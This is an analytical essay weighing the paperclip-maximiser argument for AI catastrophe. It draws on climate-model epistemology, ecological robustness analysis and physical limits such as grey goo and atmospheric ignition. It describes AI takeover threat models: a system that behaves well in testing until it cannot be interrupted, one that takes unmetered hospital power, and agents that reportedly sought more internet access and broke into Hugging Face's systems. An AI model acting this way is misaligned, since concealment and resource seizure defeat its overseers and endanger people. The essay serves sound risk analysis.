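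A partial possibility is different from an unlikely event. Geologists can give a supervolcano eruption by 2100 a low probability because they know such eruptions are rare. Some researchers think that tall ice cliffs in Antarctica could collapse one after another and raise the sea substantially by 2100, but the evidence is limited and conflicting, so nobody knows whether the ice can behave this way on that timescale. Katzav argues that giving this a low probability would hide what we don't know. Much of the disagreement over P4 seems closer to the ice cliff case, in that it is more about what is possible than about how likely it is.

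Corey Dethier (2023), in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models*, argues that possibilities should not generally replace probabilities, though he accepts that they may sometimes be the better choice. His first reason is that a model with false assumptions can still be useful. For example, astronomers can calculate planets' velocities correctly by treating the planets as points, even though this makes their densities absurdly wrong. Similarly, climate models since the 1970s have been quite good at predicting how much warming follows from a given rise in greenhouse gases.

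His second reason is that scientists use climate models to work out how much of past warming people have caused. If models could establish only possibilities, scientists could conclude only that people have possibly contributed, which is far weaker than what they do conclude. His third reason is that a list of the outcomes models produce will tend to miss extreme ones, whereas a probability distribution gives at least some information about them. Even in a well-behaved sample, it takes 14 models to have an even chance that at least one will produce an outcome whose true probability is 5%. Dethier concludes that reporting probabilities risks overstating what we know, that reporting only possibilities risks understating it, and that which error is worse depends on how the results are used.

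Katzav replies that he never objected to idealisation itself. His objection is that scientists typically can't tell what a model's past successes imply for its uncertain predictions, because the models are themselves the main tool for finding out. Around 2010, for example, models could make the Atlantic's overturning circulation collapse this century only if fresh water entered the ocean at about ten times the best estimates of the rate in past collapses. If many models share that fault, their agreement adds little evidence. On extremes, he answers that people can add what they know from outside the models, as partial possibilities if necessary. His claim is also only about what is typical, so it allows exceptions, and the studies of past warming look like a good candidate.

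Dethier's argument seems stronger where models have a long record of checked predictions. No model of a superintelligent machine has such a record, so his strongest evidence is unavailable in the paperclip case. But Katzav's standard is also hard to apply there, because it requires approximate knowledge of the basic mechanisms, and people may not have that for a new kind of machine until somebody has built one. Treating only full possibilities as dangers would repeat the IPCC's mistake of 2001.

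### The standing of each premise

Whether P1 has been shown to be possible depends on how broadly we read "maximises" in its description of a system that maximises one quantity with no stopping point. P1 is verified for narrow systems, because programmers already train software to score as many points as it can in a video game, with no score that counts as enough. The paperclip argument needs a system that pursues its quantity in everything it does and keeps doing so as its abilities grow. P1 is open in this sense, because nobody has built such a system or shown that it can't be built.

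P2 is verified, because people set machines every day to increase quantities that leave out human survival, such as points, sales, clicks and paperclips. Judging whether the makers of a very powerful system would set it to increase such a quantity requires a forecast.

P3 says that the benefits of gaining resources and resisting interruption outweigh the drawbacks. Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips gathers resources without end only because the example assumes that checking has no downside. That is a false assumption of the kind Betz warns about, so the example does little to verify P3 for real machines. The OpenAI agents that tried to get better internet access in July 2026 are better evidence that a real system can seek resources for broad instrumental reasons. But internet access is easy to get compared with farmland or power stations that people are defending. P3 is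 therefore plausibly verified for resources that are easy to get, but still open for the ones that matter most.

P4, that the system is capable enough to succeed against opposition, is open and has the least support of the five. To verify it, somebody would have to explain how the system could win, which Bostrom's story leaves out, and show that each part of the explanation fits what we know. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems got past one company's defences, but defeating governments would be much harder. In Katzav's terms, P4 is at most a partial possibility, though it clearly deserves research.

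P5 is a conditional, and its extreme form is verified. If a machine covers the Earth's surface with factories, people lose the land, water and air they need to live. This easily meets even Katzav's standard, because the mechanism is ordinary biology. If the machine took only part of what people need, they might recover, so it is an open question whether the harm would be permanent.

### Possible separately and possible together

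Suppose Anna and Ben each hold one ticket in a raffle with a single prize. Either of them may win, but not both. Showing that two things are each possible does not show that they are possible together.

The same could be true of the paperclip premises. Suppose there are only two ways to build AI. One produces systems that maximise a single quantity but never become good at more than one task. The other produces broadly capable systems, but training gives them a mixture of aims, many of which they can satisfy. P1 would be possible by the first method and P4 by the second, but no single system would make both true. Nobody knows that AI works this way, but the evidence for P1 and P4 doesn't rule it out. The clearest examples of systems that maximise a single quantity are game-playing programs, and the most worrying capabilities belong to quite different systems.

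So we need to judge each premise assuming the earlier ones are true. Curry uses a rule for this from the economist George Shackle, who measured how possible something is by how surprising it would be. Under the rule, A and B together are as surprising as whichever is more surprising, A itself or B if A is true. Someone might be only mildly surprised by a machine with one unbounded goal, or by a machine that could defeat human opposition, but astonished if a machine with one unbounded goal could also defeat human opposition. By Shackle's rule, the whole scenario should astonish them.

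Premises can also support one another. A machine capable enough for P4 could take resources more easily, which makes P3 easier to believe. Under Shackle's rule, a chain of steps doesn't become more surprising just because it is longer. If five steps are each mildly surprising given the ones before, the whole scenario is only mildly surprising. If we use probabilities instead, each uncertain step lowers the probability of the whole scenario.

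Whether the paperclip scenario as a whole is possible remains an open question. Refuting any one premise would defeat this argument, but another system, perhaps one with many goals, could still be dangerous.

### Who has to prove what

A sceptic who says "you haven't shown that this is possible" only needs to find a gap in the argument, while one who says "this is impossible" needs a refutation. Believers can likewise make the weaker claim that "you can't rule it out" or the stronger claim that "it can happen".

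Curry holds that the burden of proof depends on the method. It falls on the person who says a scenario is possible when the aim is to confirm that claim, and on the person who denies it when the aim is to refute it. She regards the two methods as complementary, so neither side bears the burden by default. A sensible way to assign it is to compare the harm from wrongly dismissing the scenario with the harm from wrongly acting on it.

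Suppose a government is considering a small research programme on whether AI systems resist being switched off. The programme is justified as long as the danger hasn't been ruled out, because the government loses only a little money if the danger isn't real. A sceptic who wants to cancel the programme on the ground that the danger is impossible should have to prove that. The case for putting the burden of proof on the optimist is even stronger when a company plans to release a powerful system that nobody could recall. The company should have to show that the system can't cause a catastrophe, and rebutting only the routes to catastrophe that critics have thought of would not be enough.

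A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI would give up its medical and other benefits, so people who want one should have to show more than that nobody has refuted the paperclip story. Showing that the scenario is a full possibility in Katzav's sense would be a reasonable minimum, and many people would also want some idea of how likely it is.

Officials sometimes avoid the problem by choosing the scenario that suits them. In 2015 an auditor told the German government that dismantling the country's nuclear power stations would cost between €29.9 billion and €77.4 billion. The energy companies had set aside €38.3 billion, and the economy minister took the report to mean that this was enough. Betz uses the case to show that people can justify almost any policy if they can pick one scenario from a wide enough range. A minister could do the same with AI by planning only for slow progress, or only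 for the paperclip maximiser.

Open possibilities can also support both sides of a debate. Betz, drawing on work by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, describes a debate in which one side rejects an option because it might lead to disaster, and the other side replies that the alternative might lead to an equally bad one. He regards both arguments as weak and preliminary. Opponents of a ban on superintelligence could cite a disaster from Bostrom's 2003 paper, a war fought with advanced nanotechnology that superintelligence might have prevented. Nobody has refuted that scenario or the paperclip one, so showing that a scenario is open can't by itself settle whether to build superintelligence.

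## Relaxing the assumptions one at a time

Every imagined case contains false assumptions, so pointing out an idealisation in the paperclip story doesn't refute it. The ending may not depend on that idealisation. We can check with a stress test, which means changing or removing an assumption and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. A conclusion is robust if it still follows under several different sets of assumptions.

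For the block on a slope, we can use physics to calculate how large the error is. Ecologists seldom have a theory that good, and nobody has one for superintelligence, so it makes sense to borrow the method ecologists use when they lack one.

### Robustness analysis in ecology

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the ecologist Richard Levins (1966) writes that a faithful model of many interacting species might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, many of which would take a lifetime each. Nobody could solve the equations, and a solution would be too complicated to mean anything to us. So he simplifies, knowing that every simplified model is false. To check whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications, he builds several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. If they all give the same result,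 he has more reason to trust it.

Some results fail this check. The usual equation for population growth is dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, where x is the population, r is its growth rate and K is the number the environment can support. A high r also makes a population crash faster whenever it exceeds K, which suggests that fast breeders will have smaller populations on average. But if predators from outside remove a fixed share p of the population in each period, the population settles at K(1 − p/r), which is larger for fast breeders. Levins calls the original result fragile and says that nobody can assert it as a biological fact.

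The philosopher Michael Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, describes the method in more detail, using a model of predators and prey. Let V be the number of prey and P the number of predators. Prey multiply at rate r, predators die at rate m, a measures how easily predators catch prey, and b measures how many new predators result from each catch. Then:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

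Both populations rise and fall forever, around averages of r/a predators and m/(ab) prey. The ratio of these averages is rb/m predators per prey animal. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so this ratio falls. For example, if r is 0.6, m is 0.3 and b is 0.1, there is one predator for every five prey. If spraying changes r to 0.5 and m to 0.4, there is one for every eight. The pesticide has helped the prey relative to their predators, which is bad for a farmer if the prey are the pests.

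No real population can grow without limit, so the next version caps the prey population at K. The endless regular cycles disappear, but the ratio of predators to prey becomes r(b/m − 1/(aK)), and a pesticide still lowers it. A pesticide also lowers the ratio in a third version, where each predator can eat only so much, so this effect is robust in a way that the regular cycles are not.

After finding a result that several models share, Weisberg looks for the common structure that produces it, works out what this structure corresponds to in the world, and searches for conditions under which the structure would not produce the result. This leads to the conclusion that, other things being equal, the result will follow if the structure is present. To apply this to a particular lake, an ecologist still has to show that the lake has the structure and that nothing else overrides its effect.

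In the paperclip case, the structure to look for is probably P3 combined with P4. A robust conclusion might be that, other things being equal, a system will take what people need if it can and if it gains more than it loses by doing so. This leaves out much of Bostrom's story, including the paperclips, but someone would still have to show that such a system will be built.

### When all the models share a mistake

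By Weisberg's account, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober object that agreement among models guarantees a true result only if we already know that at least one of the models is true. Otherwise the models may agree because they share a mistake. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, illustrate this with Schelling's model of segregation. If a result holds however far households can see across the grid, we can draw conclusions about a real city from it only if we have reason to think that one version of the model describes that city correctly.

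It is easy to vary the details of an AI scenario without relaxing a key assumption. Someone could rewrite the paperclip story with stamps, with more careful programmers or with a machine that starts in an orbiting laboratory, and reach the same ending every time. All these versions assume a machine that chooses whichever action has the highest expected value. If real systems don't choose that way, the matching endings are little evidence of what those systems would do.

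The philosophers Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni defend robustness analysis by making a more modest claim for it. As Houkes and colleagues describe their position, the method shows that a result doesn't depend on a particular doubtful assumption. This makes the result more credible only if the remaining assumptions are reasonably realistic, and we need observation to establish that. Weisberg likewise attributes our confidence in the pesticide result to evidence that equations of this kind can represent real populations.

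I think this reply succeeds, but it helps the paperclip argument less than it helps ecology. Ecologists have tested their equations against many populations, but there is no comparable record of testing whether the mathematics of expected value describes trained AI systems. Agreement among versions of the paperclip story therefore deserves less weight.

Philosophers still disagree about how much support robustness provides. *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* (Lehtinen, forthcoming) proposes rules for when robustness should raise our confidence that the shared structure produces the result, though Lehtinen accepts that this alone is not empirical confirmation. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) discusses the limits of a different defence by Jonah Schupbach, who thinks a new version of a model is useful when it rules out a rival explanation of the result.

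A failed stress test is useful whichever side is right because, as Houkes and colleagues point out, modellers learn which assumption was responsible for a result when the result disappears. Developers may be able to make sure that assumption is false of their AI systems.

### The idealisations in the paperclip story

The paperclip story contains at least seven idealisations worth testing. The table gives a more realistic alternative to each and shows which premises that change affects.

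| Idealisation | Realistic alternative | Premises affected | What becomes of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded goal | A target the system can reach, such as a million paperclips | P1, P3 | P1 is false as worded, but a similar danger remains if the system will pay any price to be surer of success. |
| One goal | Several goals, some of which may involve people | P1, P2, P3 | It fails if human survival has enough weight. If no goal protects people, little changes. |
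| Perfect consistency | Choices that vary with wording, mood of the conversation or chance | P1, P3, P4 | Long plans become less likely to succeed. Short harmful actions remain possible. |
| Free action | Actions that use up something the system values or put it at risk | P3 | It fails wherever the cost exceeds the gain. Cheap resources are still worth taking. |
| No rivals | Other AI systems, companies and governments of similar power | P3, P4 | It could become weaker or stronger, because rivals can restrain a system or provoke it. |
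| No correction during development | Developers who test, retrain and switch off early versions | P1, P2, P4 | It becomes weaker if faults show up in testing, and changes little if they stay hidden. |
| No time pressure | Deadlines, or a newer system that will soon replace this one | P3, P4 | The system has less time to prepare but more reason to act early. |

None of these changes refutes the argument in every form. Relaxing "free action" comes closest, because P3 compares gains with costs, and the story leaves out the costs.

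Correction during development is harder to assess. The programmers in Bostrom's scenario make one mistake and then lose control, whereas real developers see many weaker versions of a system before they release a strong one. If a weak version starts hoarding wire, they can find out why. But under P3, a capable system has a reason to resist interruption, and the easiest way to resist may be to behave well until nobody can interrupt it. Testing therefore helps most if the fault appears before the system can hide it.

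Consistency also matters more for harms that take longer to carry out. Researchers have measured how inconsistent current models are. A system whose goals change every few days will struggle to carry out a ten-year plan, but it can stay consistent long enough to do something harmful that takes an hour.

Language models may be poor examples of maximisers, as AI Frontiers argued, but they differ from the imagined machine in several rows of the table at once. For example, they don't have one simple goal, and their developers corrected them repeatedly. We therefore can't tell from their good behaviour which of these idealisations matters most, or whether a system with only some of these differences would behave as well.

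### The machine that wants exactly a million paperclips

Bostrom describes an agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. AI Frontiers describes a larger version, in which an agent with a target of exactly one million paperclips eventually turns the whole solar system into equipment for counting them. Both scenarios drop the unbounded goal but still assume that the agent loses nothing by acting, so they don't show that the unbounded goal made no difference.

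Suppose the agent values success at 1 and failure at 0, and is 99.9% sure that it has a million paperclips. A recount would make it 99.99% sure, raising its expected value from 0.999 to 0.9999, a gain of 0.0009. The agent will recount if effort doesn't lower its utility at all, but it will stop if the effort of recounting lowers its utility by more than 0.0009.

Even when each recount takes little effort, all possible recounts together can add no more than 0.001 to the agent's expected value, because that value is already 0.999 and certainty would raise it only to 1. The agent would convert the solar system only if the loss from doing so were less than a thousandth of the value of success.

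This suggests that designers could prevent the disaster by penalising effort, but they would have to specify the penalty correctly, which may be as hard as specifying the goal. Suppose they subtract 0.0001 from the agent's score for every kilowatt-hour it draws from the factory's supply. A recount that uses 10 kilowatt-hours carries a penalty of 0.001, so the agent doesn't recount. Then it discovers that it can use the supply of the hospital next door, which the factory's meter doesn't record. The agent now has a reason to take the hospital's electricity, because it can recount without a penalty.

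Designers can also set the penalty too high. If just making the million paperclips took 20,000 kilowatt-hours, the penalty at the same rate would be 2, twice the value of success, so the agent would make no paperclips.

The objection is a good one, but it doesn't restore the original conclusion. The agent can gain so little by counting that even a badly calibrated penalty would stop it from converting the solar system, provided the penalty covers most of the resources the project uses. The serious failures happen when the penalty leaves out something important, or when the agent can tamper with the measurement of what it uses.

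Some drawbacks don't depend on designers. If a recount is so conspicuous that it adds more than 0.0009 to the chance that alarmed neighbours will destroy the pile, the agent serves its own goal better by leaving the pile alone. A more powerful agent would be less vulnerable to the neighbours, so whether P3 is true depends partly on how capable we assume the agent is in P4.

### Relaxing assumptions in pairs

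The million-paperclip machine also shows why it isn't enough to test assumptions separately. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible would not turn the solar system into counting equipment, because it could make the same metal into paperclips. A machine that has already made its million has no other use for the metal. Giving the machine a modest target therefore removes one reason for it to limit its counting.

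Levins mentions that some modellers expect many of their unrealistic assumptions to cancel each other out. If they do, correcting only one of them makes the model worse. Suppose a man's watch is ten minutes fast and he always leaves home ten minutes after he means to. The two errors cancel, so he catches his train. If somebody fixes the watch and he still leaves late, he will miss it.

Adding rivals can also cancel the effect of relaxing another assumption. The paperclip machine is often assumed to become powerful by building better versions of itself. AI Frontiers reports an argument by Peter Salib that a rational AI might not want to do this, because it could not be sure that a more capable successor would share its goals, the same problem people face when they build AI. If Salib is right, dropping the assumption that self-improvement is safe for the machine makes P4 less likely. But if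 a rival may improve itself first, the machine may decide that building a risky successor is better than certain defeat.

In other cases, two changes help only when made together. Suppose a system values each paperclip at 1 and human survival at a trillion. It no longer has only one goal, but the Earth contains enough iron for more than a billion billion billion one-gram paperclips. If people prevented the system from using that iron, it would prefer the paperclips to their survival.

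Now suppose the system gives no value to human survival, but stops valuing additional paperclips once it has a billion. If acting has no downside for the system, it may still take everything it can reach to make sure it has its billion. Neither this limit nor valuing human survival is enough on its own. With both changes, the paperclips are never worth more than a billion and human survival is worth a trillion, so the system would not knowingly give up human survival for paperclips. Someone who tested the changes separately might wrongly conclude that both were useless.

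Inconsistency also affects correction. An inconsistent system is worse at carrying out long plans, but it is also harder to test, because it may behave well in a thousand trials and badly in the next one. A reader who counts inconsistency as a reason for optimism should therefore put less trust in testing.

Seven idealisations make 21 pairs, and 128 combinations if we allow any number of changes at once. Nobody will work through them all, so the pairs to start with are those that affect the same premise, such as rivals and time pressure, and those where one change alters the advantages or disadvantages of the other.

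### Nielsen's scenario and its critics

Michael Nielsen's talk *ASI existential risk* (2025), about artificial superintelligence (ASI), gives a good example of a story that improves under criticism. He begins with a rough sketch in which a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligent AI to help cause a deadly epidemic. He says the scenario isn't meant to convince anyone, and uses it to go through the objections sceptics usually raise.

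The first objection is that developers will train their systems to refuse. Nielsen replies that armies, open-source groups and others will want systems with fewer restrictions, and that removing safeguards is cheap. The story then only has to assume that the cultist can get hold of one AI that is willing to help, which is much easier to believe than that every AI would be.

Another objection is that a disease this deadly may not be biologically possible. He concedes that nobody knows for certain, but he thinks there is a considerable chance that it is possible, and adds that a less deadly one would still be a catastrophe. A further objection is that nobody really wants the world to end. He responds with the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that recruited more than 10,000 people. Its leaders went from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it, and their attacks killed dozens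 of people.

Nielsen's answer is less convincing when the sceptic asks what AI adds to a search of the scientific literature. He points out that current models combine sources well, but he also relies on the claim that ASI "will be far better". That is true by assumption, since the talk starts by supposing that someone has built ASI. He acknowledges this and accepts that people who expect AI to remain limited won't be worried.

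The last objection, which he considers the best, is that even if everything else in the story is plausible, governments can control dangerous equipment, police can investigate, and defenders will have ASI too. He agrees that societies have usually dealt with new technology this way and that it will work well in the short term, but he replies that it works only if capabilities grow slowly enough for institutions to adapt. As a warning, he recalls the admiral who told President Truman, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. This example shows that experts can be badly wrong, but not how often that happens.

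Once these assumptions are relaxed, the argument shifts from one cultist and one machine to whether defences can keep up with new dangers. Both sides can look for evidence on that.

The revised scenario doesn't support the paperclip argument, even though both end in catastrophe. Nielsen's AI does what someone asks, so his scenario doesn't depend on P1, P2 or P3. Two scenarios with the same ending are evidence of a robust conclusion only if something they share produces that ending. The obvious candidate is that both AIs are extremely capable, and Nielsen does think the basic danger is the power such systems confer, whether or not they escape control. Readers who reject the paperclip maximiser therefore still have to answer his argument, but it isn't evidence about what an AI would want.

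### Signs of a bad stress test

Lehtinen points out that if modellers vary only assumptions they already expected to be irrelevant, support for their conclusion barely increases. Replacing paperclips with stamps, for example, changes nothing that anyone doubted. A useful stress test varies the assumptions that a well-informed opponent would pick. Sceptics can be selective too, for example by adding rivals that restrain the machine while ignoring the possibility that those rivals provoke it.

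It is also a bad sign if the defender meets each objection by giving the agent more power. A critic says that people would notice the agent buying up steel, and the defender answers that it would be clever enough to hide its purchases. The critic says it would run out of chips, and the defender answers that it would design better ones. The critic mentions the army, and the defender answers that the agent could persuade the generals. Each answer might be reasonable alone, but together they turn P4 into a claim of unlimited capability, which no objection can defeat.

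The remedy is to write down what the machine can do before considering objections. If a reply needs a new ability, the defender should add it to P4 and accept that P4 is now harder to believe. The same rule applies to optimists who answer every danger by assuming that the developers will have foreseen it.

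## Setting limits on what the imagined system could do

We need some way to decide what the machine in P4 can do. Nobody has a theory of how much a given amount of intelligence can achieve, but we can sometimes set limits without one. For example, a homeowner who doesn't know how clever the local burglars are still knows that none of them can carry a two-tonne safe downstairs alone.

To set a limit, an assessor can identify a resource that every way of doing a task must use, then compare the least the task needs with the most the machine could have. If the task needs more, the machine can't do it, however clever it is. The usual mistake in these arguments is to overlook a way of doing the task that doesn't need that resource. For example, a burglar who isn't strong enough to carry away a safe may still be able to steal its contents by opening it.

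### Limits that apply to any machine

The laws of physics set the firmest limits, but many of them are too loose to help. For example, no signal travels faster than light, but light could get halfway round the Earth in about 0.07 seconds, which is much faster than any government can respond. The delay would matter mainly to a system spread across several planets, or to one whose processors had to exchange results between continents thousands of times a second.

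Energy limits computation. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a minimum called Landauer's limit. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts, so a conventional computer running on all of it could erase about 6 × 10³⁷ bits a second. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, but if each brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, eight billion people perform 8 × 10²⁴. That is trillions of times less, so a machine could stay far below the physical limit and still outthink everyone.

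Limits on prediction are tighter, because in a chaotic system small errors in what we know about the present grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, and a forecast is useless once its error has grown a thousandfold, the forecast lasts about ten doublings, or 20 days. A machine that measured everything a million times more precisely would gain about 20 doublings, or 40 days, so its forecasts would reach only three times as far. For real weather the gain would probably be smaller, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms.

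Nobody has measured how chaotic human affairs are. If they are anything like the weather, no planner can reliably predict what a particular minister will say in eleven months. This is a good reason to doubt scenarios in which the system predicts every countermeasure, but a much weaker objection to plans that the system can correct as it goes. A chess program can win by keeping a good position, without predicting what its opponent will play twenty moves from now.

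Experiments and construction also take time, and faster thinking doesn't make cells divide or concrete set faster. If a drug takes ten years to develop and six of those are spent waiting for trial results, a machine that did all the thinking instantly would still need six years. It might save more time by running trials in parallel or replacing some of them with simulations. It could also choose work that involves little waiting. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 needed only days, because they could test software in seconds and had nothing to build.

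At present, the tightest limit is probably the system's dependence on people. AI systems run on chips that thousands of specialised suppliers help to make, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. People also mine the metals and repair the power lines. An AI system that killed everyone today would soon stop working. But it could pay people to help it or deceive them into helping, so this limit is a better argument against early extinction than against a gradual loss of control. The limit will also weaken if people build robots that can do this work.

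### Igniting the atmosphere

The scientists who built the atomic bomb also had to consider a runaway process, in which an explosion would ignite the whole atmosphere. The explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and the energy from that fusion could heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction. In 1946, a year after the first test, three Manhattan Project physicists argued against this possibility in a Los Alamos report, LA-602.

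They compared the energy that hot air loses as radiation with the energy it gains from fusion. If the losses are greater at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Where they were unsure of a number, they chose one that exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they collided hard enough. Even so, they concluded that energy losses "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions" (report quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

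At lower temperatures the losses are thousands of times greater than the gains, but the ratio falls as the air gets hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 a little above 100 billion degrees. That margin would be uncomfortable by itself, because underestimating the energy from fusion by 60% would remove it. However, a bomb would also have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to that temperature, since in a smaller ball the particles from each fusion would escape before passing on their energy. This would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, while the plutonium core of the first test bomb was about nine centimetres across. In a ball of air that large, the escaping radiation would also take extra energy from the electrons it met.

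The physicists still allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. They asked for further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment. Later work supported their conclusion. Measurements in the 1970s indicated that nitrogen nuclei fuse less than half as readily as the physicists had assumed. In 1979, scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. To ignite, the oceans would need about 20 times as much deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

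The calculation was possible because air contains only a few kinds of nucleus, and physicists had equations for how hot air gains and loses energy. A similar calculation for P4 would have to compare what a machine gains by taking resources with what it loses to opposition, under every strategy it might use, and nobody can list those strategies. But we can still follow the physicists in assuming the more dangerous possibility wherever we are unsure. If a plan fails even when we assume that the machine has perfect judgement and free electricity, and that everyone around it is easily fooled, we have good reason to think the plan won't work, provided our reasoning contains no mistake.

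### Machines that copy themselves

In the imagined "grey goo" process, which is closer to the paperclip maximiser, microscopic robots eat living things and turn them into more robots. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas estimated how fast this could happen. He starts with a robot of about 70 million atoms that builds a copy of itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed the copying, the descendants of one robot would consume the world's 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter in 7,600 seconds, or about two hours.

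He then looks for things that would slow the robots down. Robots released in one place and drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would take about 30 days to cover the Earth, but an attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to 40 minutes. This limit therefore protects much more against an accident than against an attack. Sulphur is scarce enough that robots of existing designs might take up to 41 times as long to copy themselves.

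The most important limit in Freitas's analysis is heat. He estimates that building a kilogram of robots would release about 100 megajoules (MJ). At that rate, the final doubling, in which the robots consume the remaining half of all living matter, would release up to 5 × 10²³ joules. If the Earth's surface warmed by 4°C, the planet would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives from the Sun. Radiating away the heat from the final doubling would then take up to 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or roughly 20 months. Robots that worked faster would make the Earth hotter and be easier to detect.

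Freitas's minimum times for the final doubling depend heavily on how much heat the robots release:

| Heat released per kilogram built | If the Earth warms by about 4°C | If its surface reaches the boiling point of water |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ | 20 months | 12 days |
| 10 MJ | 2 months | 28 hours |
| 1 MJ | 6 days | 3 hours |
| 0.1 MJ | 14 hours | 17 minutes |

At Freitas's preferred figure of 100 MJ, heat would lengthen the time from two hours to 20 months, which would give people time to respond. But the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler thought that 0.1 MJ might be possible in theory, and at that figure the process would take 14 hours. Freitas answers that nobody knows how to design such an efficient robot. This is a reasonable argument about early robots, but it is weaker if a superintelligence might design better ones.

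The estimate also depends on where the heat goes. Freitas calculates that burning all living matter would warm the oceans and land by only about 0.01°C if the heat spread evenly through them. If all the heat stayed in the robots and their food, they would warm by about 5,000°C. He expects most of it to stay close to the robots. *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem* (McCluskey, 2000) questions his assumption that all the heat would hinder the robots by making them work at higher temperatures.

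Critics also complained that Freitas gave the defenders better technology than the attackers. In his plan for protecting the biosphere, about 10²¹ tiny machines would inspect nearly every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, endorses Hal Finney's objection that the attacking robots can't even match the efficiency of green plants. By Freitas's own figures, the biosphere uses about 38 MJ to fix a kilogram of carbon, while he assumes that building a kilogram of robots takes 100 MJ.

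The objection is fair, because the heat limit gives people time to respond but doesn't stop the robots, and that time is useless unless people are watching and have a defence ready. The warning could also be short. In one of Freitas's scenarios, airborne, solar-powered robots copy themselves until they block out the Sun. They go from blocking 1% of sunlight, which existing instruments could detect, to blocking nearly all of it in only about 3.5 hours. Freitas hopes that better dust monitors would detect them sooner.

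We can do the same calculation for paperclips. Making steel from ore takes roughly 20 MJ per kilogram. If waste heat could warm the Earth by no more than 4°C, the paperclip maximiser could make about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ kilograms a year, around 8,000 times what the world's steelworks produce now. At that rate, turning all the Earth's iron into paperclips would take more than 100 million years. The heat limit would therefore greatly delay the end of Bostrom's story, but people would still lose their farmland and water long before the iron ran out.

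### The Darwinian demon

Biologists also have an imaginary creature without limits, and a much better explanation of why it doesn't exist. The Darwinian demon, which Richard Law named in 1979, maximises every component of fitness at once. It reproduces from the moment it is born, has unlimited offspring and never dies.

Real organisms have limited energy, and energy used for one thing is not available for another. Suppose a fish has 100 units of energy for making eggs, and an egg that takes s units survives with probability 1 − 1/s, for any s above 1. The fish can lay 100/s eggs, so the expected number of survivors is (100/s)(1 − 1/s). If each egg takes 1.25 units, the fish lays 80 and 16 survive. At 4 units it lays 25 and about 19 survive. The best choice is 2 units, which gives 50 eggs and 25 survivors, the most that 100 units allow. That limit is far tighter than any we could derive from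 the speed of light. Biologists can also test ideas of this kind, for example by adding eggs to birds' nests and counting the chicks that live.

To set a similar limit on the machine in P4, we would need to know what limited resource its abilities share, and how much improving one ability, such as planning, would weaken another, such as concealment. Nobody has measured this for the abilities that matter in P4. Computing power is an obvious candidate for the shared resource, but companies can buy more of it, and models trained with more of it often improve at mathematics, programming and writing together.

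Trade-offs can exist despite that pattern. Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong explained in 1986 why a similar pattern misleads biologists. People with bigger houses tend to have more expensive cars because they have more money, even though nobody can spend the same money on both. Similarly, a model with a fixed budget might have to give up some skill at planning to become better at deception, while a model with twice the budget could be better at both.

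The "no free lunch" theorems of computer science are too loose to limit what an imagined system could do, though some people use them for this purpose. They imply that no search method outperforms any other on average across all possible problems, but a machine only has to do well on the problems our world contains.

Freitas found a specific trade-off between speed and concealment, which suggests a more promising approach. An AI might face a similar trade-off if it needed a lot of extra computing power, because large data centres use electricity that grid operators can measure. The trade-off would be much weaker if the AI could spread the work over thousands of machines that were already running.

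### RAND's study of extinction

Researchers at RAND, an American organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, started from human extinction and asked what an AI would need to cause it. They published the work as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Its first author, Michael Vermeer, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

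The team hypothesised at the start that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. The researchers asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. They defined extinction as the death of every human being, so the collapse of civilisation did not count.

"On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence", a 2025 RAND report, examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and changes to the climate. It concluded that a nuclear war would most likely leave survivors, even if an AI launched every warhead in the world. It could not rule out extinction through engineered diseases, although an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. It found that speeding up ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, but it could not rule out extinction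 through the deliberate release of much stronger greenhouse gases.

Vermeer writes that an AI would need to do four things to cause human extinction: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after people were gone. He also finds it plausible that somebody could build an AI able to do all four, perhaps without meaning to.

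The study only partly supports the starting hypothesis. The team found no route to extinction that an AI could easily take, but it could not rule out two routes. In Betz's terms, extinction by either route remains an open possibility. Vermeer says it is "not absurd" to think that AI could kill us all, though he opposes halting AI development over that risk.

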